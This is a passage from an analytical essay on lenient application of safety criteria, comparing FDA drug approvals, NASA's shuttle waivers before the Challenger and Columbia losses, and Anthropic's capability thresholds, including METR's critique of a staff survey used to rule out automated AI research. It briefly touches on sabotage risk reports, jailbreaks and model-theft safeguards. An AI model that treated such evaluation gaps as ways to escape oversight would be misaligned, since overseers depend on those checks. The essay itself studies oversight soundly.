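| Safety | 52% | 54% | 53% |

Effectiveness was a problem in 59% of refusals, but in only 39% of refusals of drugs that were later approved, so looking only at the letters for those drugs would understate how common the problem was. Drugs with effectiveness problems were less likely to be approved eventually. The FDA's vaguest criterion therefore stopped a lot of drugs, many of them permanently.

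Even a complete set of letters could not show which criteria the FDA reads leniently. One letter may list several problems, any of which would have been enough to block approval. Companies also abandon many drugs after poor trials without ever applying, much as developers redesign a dam before biologists review it. Reviewers who expect a dispute may emphasise a manufacturing fault because it is easier to prove than a lack of benefit.

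The larger difficulty is that assessors can read a criterion generously and still reject many drugs under it, if those drugs fall far short of it. To measure leniency, researchers would again need outside experts to judge the same files without knowing the official verdict.

### When every endpoint must succeed

Some trials require a drug to meet several criteria, all of them precisely defined. A migraine drug might stop the pain but leave patients too nauseous to work. If the FDA considers both effects essential, the trial has two *co-primary endpoints*, and the drug must produce a statistically significant improvement in each. At the usual 5% cutoff, a drug with no effect on an endpoint has a 5% chance of appearing to change it, for better or worse, and a 2.5% chance of appearing to improve it.

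A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. If a trial has 90% power on each of two independent endpoints, a drug that works on both will succeed on both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With four endpoints, the figure is 66%. Similarly, when a candidate must meet every criterion on a list, a longer list makes it more likely that a good candidate will fail. Correlation between the endpoints helps only a little. If two endpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the joint power is about 83%.

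Some people have proposed relaxing the cutoff for each endpoint to 6% or 7% to make up for the lost power. This is the rational correction for false fails, and they are asking for it openly. Supporters can point out that requiring two successes is already very strict, because a drug that does nothing has only about a 0.06% chance of passing both independent tests.

The FDA rejected the idea of a weaker test in its 2022 guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. It reasoned that such a test would undermine the assurance that the drug affects each aspect of the disease the agency considers essential.

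The disagreement arises because people have different bad drugs in mind. A drug that does nothing will almost never pass, even with the looser cutoff. But a drug that relieves pain and does nothing for nausea will nearly always pass the pain test, so only the nausea test can stop it. Moving the cutoff from 5% to 7% raises its chance of passing that test from 2.5% to 3.5%.

The proposal would also do little for good drugs. A 7% cutoff would raise their chance of succeeding on both endpoints from 81% to 85%. Getting back to 90% would require a cutoff of nearly 11%, which would more than double the risk of passing the drug that works only on pain.

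Companies can restore the joint power to 90% at the usual cutoff by enrolling about 23% more patients. The FDA can also require success on fewer outcomes. It used to expect migraine drugs to succeed on pain, nausea, sensitivity to light and sensitivity to sound. Since 2018 it has accepted success on pain and on whichever other symptom bothers the patient most. The FDA changed this requirement openly, and in the example above the change raised the joint power from 66% to 81% without weakening either remaining test.

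Co-primary endpoints are the clearest case so far in which the number of criteria created pressure to relax each one. The pressure came from people who wanted more good drugs to pass. The assessor resisted it, which was easier because the cutoff is sharp.

### The defence of flexibility

Some diseases have too few patients to provide the usual evidence. A trial with 90% power to detect a moderate effect, half a standard deviation, needs about 170 patients. Two trials need 340, so nobody can run both if only 300 Americans have the disease. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on individualised treatments for diseases so rare that randomised trials are not feasible. In October the FDA (2026) began work on a wider framework for rare diseases, based on the evidence that small groups of patients can provide.

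Reviewers seem to be more flexible when refusal would hurt patients more. *Use of Clinical Outcome Assessments in New Drug Approvals* examined 14 neurology drugs approved from 2017 to 2021. It classed the approval of edaravone, for the fatal nerve disease ALS, as highly flexible, but not the approvals of three migraine drugs. The same seven grounds for refusal applied to all of these drugs, so the number of grounds cannot explain the difference.

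This flexibility may be good policy. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of refusing good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the FDA should accept about a 24% to 28% chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they favoured a stricter limit of 1.2% to 1.5%. The figures depend on how one values the harms, but the calculation shows why a single cutoff can be too strict for one disease and too lax for another.

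Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, a surrogate for longer survival. Deaths from the disease then fell enough to show in national statistics. If the FDA had waited for proof of longer survival, some patients would have died without the drug. But imatinib is a favourable example, and the FDA also relied on a surrogate when it approved aducanumab.

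Critics also worry that the FDA applies its flexibility unevenly. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, accuses the agency of choosing according to political and personal whims and wants consistent standards for all new products. In February 2026 the FDA announced its easier default for drugs a day after agreeing to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which it had at first refused to consider, as AJMC noted. The episode shows that officials can use the same discretion to be strict with one product and lenient with another, though it does not prove bias.

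One remedy is to settle more of the standard in advance. The law already lets a company and the FDA agree in writing on the design and size of a trial. Once testing begins, the FDA can depart from the agreement only if the company consents or the director of the reviewing division documents a substantial scientific issue. Such agreements could also state which results would count as substantial evidence. The FDA could still accept weaker evidence for a rare disease, but it would have to decide to do so before anyone knew whether the drug had worked.

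## Space Shuttle waivers

The space shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. NASA's list of failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew had more than four thousand entries, compared with the seven grounds on which the FDA can refuse a new drug. Most of those entries needed a signed exception, called a waiver, before the shuttle could fly. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard.

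### The Critical Items List

NASA's engineers rated each shuttle part by what would happen if it failed in the worst conditions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the scheme in its 1986 report. A *Criticality 1* part could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew if it failed. A *Criticality 1R* part had a backup, so both would have to fail to do the same harm. Lower ratings covered parts whose failure could at most end the mission early. The *Critical Items List* recorded the dangerous parts and gave an argument for keeping each one, called a *retention rationale*.

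A 1977 design rule required most systems to be *fail-safe*, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after one failure. The rule exempted the main structure, the heat shield and pressure vessels. Criticality 1 parts did not meet this rule and needed a waiver.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the list had 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 had one of the two top ratings. Of those, 3,233 (77%) had waivers, and more than 36% of the waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. To review each waiver once a decade, NASA would have had to review about 320 a year.

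The waivers covered parts that really did break the design rule, not false fails. More accurate tests would have left those parts just as dangerous. False fails could be a separate problem on a list this long. If each of the 4,222 items had even a 0.1% chance of a false fail, false fails would ground a sound shuttle about 98.5% of the time.

The board says NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. Some parts may have been impossible to change, but others were only slow or expensive to change. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that several safety groups had found NASA more likely to waive a requirement than to fix the problem. The fail-safe rule was fairly precise, but the test for granting an exception was vague. A 1988 review quoted by the board called the waiver decisions subjective and found few consistent criteria for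 approving or rejecting waivers. It also found that the rationales for retaining parts were biased toward proving the design safe. An inquiry later found the same fault in the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

Before each launch, NASA held a *flight readiness review*. It began with the contractors, moved up through the NASA centres responsible for the hardware and the shuttle programme, and ended at headquarters. Managers at each level were supposed to raise unsolved problems and explain why the shuttle could fly anyway.

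### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The shuttle's two booster rockets were stacks of steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, and putty protected the rings from the heat. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The second ring might then lose contact with the metal and be useless as a backup. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". NASA nevertheless rated the joint 1R in 1980, while acknowledging in the same entry that the backup might not work once pressure in the motor had built up.

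| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 to March 1983 | More tests showed that the second ring was not a reliable backup | Changed the rating to Criticality 1, then waived the fail-safe rule |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Accepted some erosion, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
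| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring after a launch at 53°F | Accepted the risk |
| June 1985 | A primary ring near the nozzle had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for each later flight |

The 1983 waiver covered the lack of a reliable backup but set no limit on damage to the primary ring. Managers decided how much was acceptable separately, in problem reports and readiness reviews, and they kept accepting more. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, agreed when a commission member suggested that his criteria for flight had risen along with the damage.

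The launch constraint was subject to both a signed exception and a lenient reading. Marshall's written definition said that a serious open problem blocked a launch until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant "we have to address the observations". He said he asked whether new damage was within NASA's past experience, which is a much easier test to pass than the written one.

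Mulloy argued that the worst damage would not recur. NASA believed that putty had hidden a faulty ring during a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch, so it raised the pressure to 200. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. The nozzle joint showed damage or heating on 12% of flights before NASA first raised the test pressure, 56% after that increase, and 88% once the pressure reached 200.

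Even under Mulloy's easier test, Challenger should not have launched. The joint was at about 31°F on the morning of the launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and had seen no clear pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. A joint in the right booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

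### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the book popularised the term *normalization of deviance* for how departures from safety rules become ordinary in an organisation. Vaughan came to think that NASA's staff were following the agency's own procedures when they granted the waivers, which members of the Presidential Commission had treated as reckless. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'." Engineering analysis and a series of safe landings had convinced the staff that they could fly. She told Retro Report that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

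If Vaughan is right, leniency can grow with the number of times a part has passed, even if it is the only part on the list. This can happen without bad faith, because a safe flight is some evidence that a part is safe, though weaker evidence than it seems. Even if every launch had a 12% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number before Challenger.

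But not everyone at NASA and Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that they risked losing a flight. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. Some senior officials never had the chance to get used to the problem. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup. Vaughan's own account allows for this lack of knowledge. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she argued that poor communication between NASA's layers of management, or "structural secrecy", made the problem worse.

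NASA's reluctance to stop flying probably also played a part. Two NASA managers told the commission that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so that the shuttle's sixth flight could go ahead a week later, although the official who signed it denied any connection. According to an August 1985 Thiokol memo, some of the promising long-term repairs would take several years. Thiokol had 43 design ideas for the main joints by then, so NASA could have redesigned the joints, but it would have had to accept a long delay or fly with the old ones in the meantime. Calling the joint unacceptable would have disrupted flights just as much if it had been the only item on the list.

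### Foam and the meaning of "accepted risk"

The rule about the shuttle's fuel tank was less open to interpretation. Insulating foam covered the tank, and the design specification prohibited debris from coming off the tank's critical zone except through normal wear from heating. On the first flight, debris damaged the heat shield so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with available images.

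The specification still prohibited debris, so managers used vaguer categories to explain why the shuttle could fly. A problem was "in-family" if NASA had already encountered, analysed and understood it. An "accepted risk" was a known threat from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Foam loss recurred constantly, and NASA did not fully understand its causes. Yet in 1992, after a single loss of foam, one office called the damage an accepted risk while another said the loss was not a safety issue. In 1993, managers called foam loss in-family.

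In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long broke off near one of the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle, and hit a booster. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from that spot as an *in-flight anomaly*, which someone had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. This time managers instead assigned engineers an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline that eventually fell after the next two flights. This was a case of narrowed scope, because the rule about anomalies no longer applied to the foam loss. The board thought pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on schedule had influenced the decision.

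At the next readiness review, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. Its calculation left out three known losses. The board later estimated that foam came off there on about 10% of flights. Foam came off there again on January 16, 2003, and hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1.

NASA granted many waivers and also read its criteria leniently, probably because the two practices dealt with different problems. Waivers let the shuttle fly for years with a permanent design weakness. Fresh damage raised the question of whether to delay the next launch, and NASA avoided the delay by calling the damage familiar.

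### What the records did

The paperwork let investigators reconstruct what had happened. The Presidential Commission could name the official who signed the O-ring waiver, give the date, compare the stated reasons with the test results, and then question the people responsible. The foam decisions also left some records, but their lenient labels were a poor guide to the danger. NASA had not noticed two earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank until the Columbia board asked it to review the photographs.

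The records were much less useful to the people deciding whether to launch. Most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still listed the O-ring joint as 1R after NASA had changed the rating, so a reader could think the joint still had a dependable backup. Managers above Marshall did not know about the launch constraint. On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed, and the constraint did not come up in the readiness review.

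The number of waivers made this worse. A team that reviewed the programme after an engine malfunction in 1999 said that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers. The length of the list seems to have mattered here because it spread attention thinly, as may also happen on a busy ethics board. It doesn't follow that managers judged each part more leniently because there were thousands of others.

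The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows that an organisation can run a dangerous technology without thousands of waivers. The Navy began it two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Columbia board found that SUBSAFE's requirements were achievable and that the Navy granted few exceptions. A project manager could not change a requirement without approval from independent technical staff. The consequence of missing a requirement was also less drastic than grounding a fleet, because a submarine awaiting its new certificate could still sail, within limits on its depth and manoeuvres. Any of these differences could explain why the Navy needed so few waivers.

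### After Columbia

The board recommended giving sole power to grant waivers to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so managers could no longer make that decision themselves, as they had in October 2002. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick on FlightGlobal. NASA moved the technical requirements to its chief engineer's office, and a task group checking the reforms said in a report on SpaceRef that this met the board's intent.

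NASA also reviewed its waivers and, according to Kelly, had cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500 by June 2005. The earlier total exceeds the board's figure partly because it included waivers for less critical problems. The cuts left managers with a list short enough to read, but they did not make the shuttle proportionally safer, because many of the cancelled waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew.

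In some respects NASA became much stricter. In July 2005, on the first flight after the accident, large pieces of foam came off again, though too late in the ascent to pose much danger. Managers had often flown again quickly after such losses. This time NASA studied the cause, removed a foam ramp from the tank and did not launch again for nearly a year, according to its final return-to-flight plan (NASA, 2007). Fear of another disaster is an obvious reason. Such caution may not last. In 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, Mission Control had the crew inspect their heat shield after a debris strike, but in 2003 managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit.

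Strictness after an accident can also be misdirected. Critical observations from the return-to-flight review, also on SpaceRef, suggested that NASA may have been wrong to commit to all of the board's return-to-flight recommendations before comparing them with the other risks it was tracking.

When the next shuttle was ready in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety declined to approve the launch because NASA had not yet redesigned some other foam ramps on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the heat shield. The shuttle launched on July 4 and landed safely.

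## Anthropic's capability thresholds

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. NASA's administrator had the same authority over the 2006 shuttle launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the steps before the company's decision. Three internal teams test the model and summarise their findings in a report, a fourth team criticises the report, and the company consults outside experts. Everyone involved except those experts works for Anthropic, which wants to release the model.

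### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed the company to pause development and release if a model reached a new level before the matching protections were ready. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above, the levels for the most dangerous models, largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

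In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed how the company judged a model. The first version relied on tests chosen in advance, with a safety margin so that they would give warning before a model became dangerous. Version 2.0 instead required an argument, based on all the available evidence, that the model was far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too conservative.

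On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also lists lapses that it admitted at the time. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, which could have made the models look weaker than they were. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the required margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it should track compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

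Version 2 did guard against lenient reading by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. American drug law similarly puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this rule and set four thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research and development (R&D).

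| Threshold | A model crosses it if it can | What crossing required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
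| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company had made the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states, and probably another written case |

Anthropic worries about automated research because it could speed up AI progress so much that nobody has time to assess each new model properly. A model that can do such research might also be able to act on its own in other dangerous ways. As a first filter, the company asked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it couldn't, Anthropic could conclude that it was below both research thresholds without further tests.

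### The biological threshold in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3, though it had not shown that it had. Anthropic later said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but that those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

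More than nine months after the decision, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Opus 4 may therefore have been a false fail, and Anthropic knowingly accepted that possibility.

That was easier to accept because the remedy was affordable. Anthropic had developed filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and it says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so the release went ahead. This is only one decision, though, and Anthropic might have made the same one under a harsher penalty if no other reading of the evidence was defensible.

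The company also made the safeguards easier to satisfy that month. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3. Under the earlier text, ASL-3 security did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic logged the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

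Anthropic had a sensible argument for the change. When a weapons threshold concerns large numbers of amateurs, harm is more likely to come from a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. Karnofsky also recalls that staff had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against technical employees with authorised access to the model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available, and others disagreed. The footnote only clarified the rule under the second reading, but under the first it removed a requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it.

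In May 2025, then, Anthropic read the capability threshold strictly but narrowed the scope of the safeguards.

### The survey of sixteen

By November 2025, the automated tests for AI R&D-4 were becoming less useful. Anthropic could easily rule out the threshold only when a model scored below certain levels, and Claude Opus 4.5 had just reached them. So the company also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do an entry-level researcher's whole job, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025).

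Anthropic then promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report would meet the main requirement that applies once a model crosses AI R&D-4, so the company could comply with its policy without settling difficult cases near the threshold.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed the limits on most of the tests in one set, and Anthropic said it would stop using them. One of these tests asks a model to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold. It used an experimental *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and its speedup was more than double what it achieved with the usual one. Better scaffolds might therefore bring out abilities that the other tests had missed.

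Anthropic had designed these tests to be easier than the threshold, so a low score could show that a model had not reached it, but a high score could not show whether it had. Dropping a test because a model has done too well on it therefore differs from the FDA's switch to a vaguer criterion when aducanumab was failing the usual one, though the two may look similar.

The finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff because the automated tests were saturated. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, given three months of work on scaffolds and tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher.

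| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even with three months of improvements | 11 |
| Likely with those improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted the last five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

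Anthropic had also broadened its survey, which had previously covered mostly heavy users, to include people from general research and infrastructure. Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so the new sample could be more representative, but people who use a model less may also know less about what it can do. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These estimates were lower than in the earlier surveys.

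Anthropic had not decided in advance how many "likely" answers would count against the model. It said only that it would expect many such answers, across most or all of its fields of work, from a model that had crossed AI R&D-4. Five out of 16 might not have met that standard anyway, so the follow-ups may have made the finding look firmer without changing it.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but in the system card it called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. In effect, Anthropic still did most of what crossing would have required. It already had ASL-3 security in place, and on February 10 it published the sabotage report it had promised.

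### METR's review

The same survey was the main evidence on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published later that month. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

The most serious problem with the survey was its answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, the survey would have given the same result as if they had all thought there was no chance. The test in the policy in force was whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, and treating everything below 50% as unlikely is about the most lenient possible reading of the word. METR suggested adding an option for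 less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and staff were told at the start that their replies would be a main input on ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose, but plausible that this framing made them more likely to give answers that ruled out the threshold.

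METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied more risk. These follow-ups could correct people who had wrongly answered "likely", but not those who had wrongly answered "unlikely". New York's schools had made a similarly one-sided check when they re-marked only exam papers just below the pass mark. Staff might also feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed staff strongly, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

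One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it inaccurate to report that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. It would have been accurate to say that 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its Risk Report.

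A sample of 16 is also small. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had thought the model good enough, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. Staff may also misjudge how AI affects their work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down, so such errors can make a model look either more or less capable than it is.

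Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI can speed up research without entirely replacing researchers. METR noted that progress could still accelerate enormously if models did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because it had evidence beyond the original Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

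If Anthropic's staff had been reasoning in the company's favour, an outsider should have judged the same file more strictly. METR judged the reasoning more strictly but reached the same verdict. This is only a rough test of bias, because METR already knew Anthropic's answer and had evidence that did not exist when the company decided. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

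### Where the pressure lay

Karnofsky gives the most direct testimony about leniency from inside an AI company. He describes "enormous" pressure at Anthropic to declare that dangerous capabilities were absent and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He attributes this pressure to the severity of the required response. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have had to protect the model from theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He also thought that a pause by one company would do the public little good.

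His view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls deserves less weight than his description of the pressure, since people tend not to notice when their reasoning is motivated. He had also spent a year arguing for a new policy, and one of his main arguments was that the old one created a harmful incentive. But he was publicly admitting something unflattering about his employer.

The pressure he describes did not directly apply to the Opus 4.6 survey, which concerned AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would have required a document Anthropic was already writing and security it already had. Reluctance to trigger a pause is therefore a poor explanation for the survey's faults, unless staff saw "ASL-4" in the title and assumed a "likely" answer would have much worse consequences. The faults may have had a more ordinary cause, such as haste or inexperience with surveys.

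CBRN-4 is a better threshold to check for leniency, because crossing it could have forced a pause. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower limits on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic still ruled out that it had crossed the threshold, based largely on expert judgement and a trial in which people with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each plan, out of a possible 18.

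In earlier rounds, Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, so people using the model would have to average far fewer failures before the result caused concern.

| Model the experts used | Average critical failures | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 days |
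| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 days |

Opus 4.6 would have passed under either limit, so the change did not affect the finding. Anthropic disclosed the change and said that, after consulting experts, it thought the new limit better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. But the change came after the previous model had come within about one failure of the old limit, and it made the next rule-out easier. The company also admitted that the CBRN-4 rule-out was less clear than it would have liked.

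### Version 3 drops the implied pause

On February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic itself promises more modest measures, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. It no longer implies that it will pause whenever it cannot keep the risk acceptably low.

Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months instead of a pass-or-fail finding. The report must describe what the models can do, how the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic has moved from an all-must-pass rule towards a compensatory one, under which a large enough benefit can outweigh a danger that would have been a reason to stop under the old policy.

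Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has or will soon have a *highly capable* model (one that crosses the new threshold for automated research), and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such arguments, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

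Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing one did not persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place, so pausing alone could let developers with weaker protections take the lead. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it rewrote the policy openly because such definitions would have undermined the policy's spirit.

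Karnofsky expected the change to make the company's findings more honest. Under the old policy, staff would have had to keep arguing either that a model was below a threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. The company can state in a Risk Report that the risk is high without automatically having to stop.

The new policy still leaves an incentive to play down risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and justifies its own models partly by comparing them with competitors' models, it has to describe how the models compare and what it has done to push for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These requirements are much milder than a pause, but an executive might still prefer to avoid them by writing that the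 risk is low.

Version 3 also requires a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with no fixed penalty for missing them. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company did this in October, nearly three months early. So Anthropic sometimes meets safety goals without the threat of a pause, though here it judged its own success.

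### The critics' reply

Many critics of version 3 accept that the old promise was unworkable, but they object that people had relied on it and that a looser policy makes it easier for a company to reason its way to the answer it wants. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits the company with honesty for announcing the change in advance. He still thinks it broke its promises and now relies on "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits exceed the risks.

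Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The policy had always contained an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz argues that version 3 goes much further, because Anthropic could now be the first to cross. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period to its own real disadvantage.

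Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, disliked version 3 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would pause. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a commitment it won't follow. They also warn that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework".

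Both sides can be right about leniency. Removing a severe penalty should make assessors more willing to report danger. A vague test of whether benefits justify risks then makes it easier to go ahead despite their reports. NASA's experience is a warning, because the agency put its waivers in writing and still granted thousands.

### Findings under the new policy

Versions 2.2 and 3 each have four thresholds, but version 3 changed the penalty for crossing one. If the severity of the earlier penalty made Anthropic reluctant to declare a threshold crossed, Anthropic should now do so more readily. However, version 3 also changed the AI research threshold, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

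| Version | What counts as crossing the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Replacing an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4), or dramatically speeding up AI progress (AI R&D-5) |
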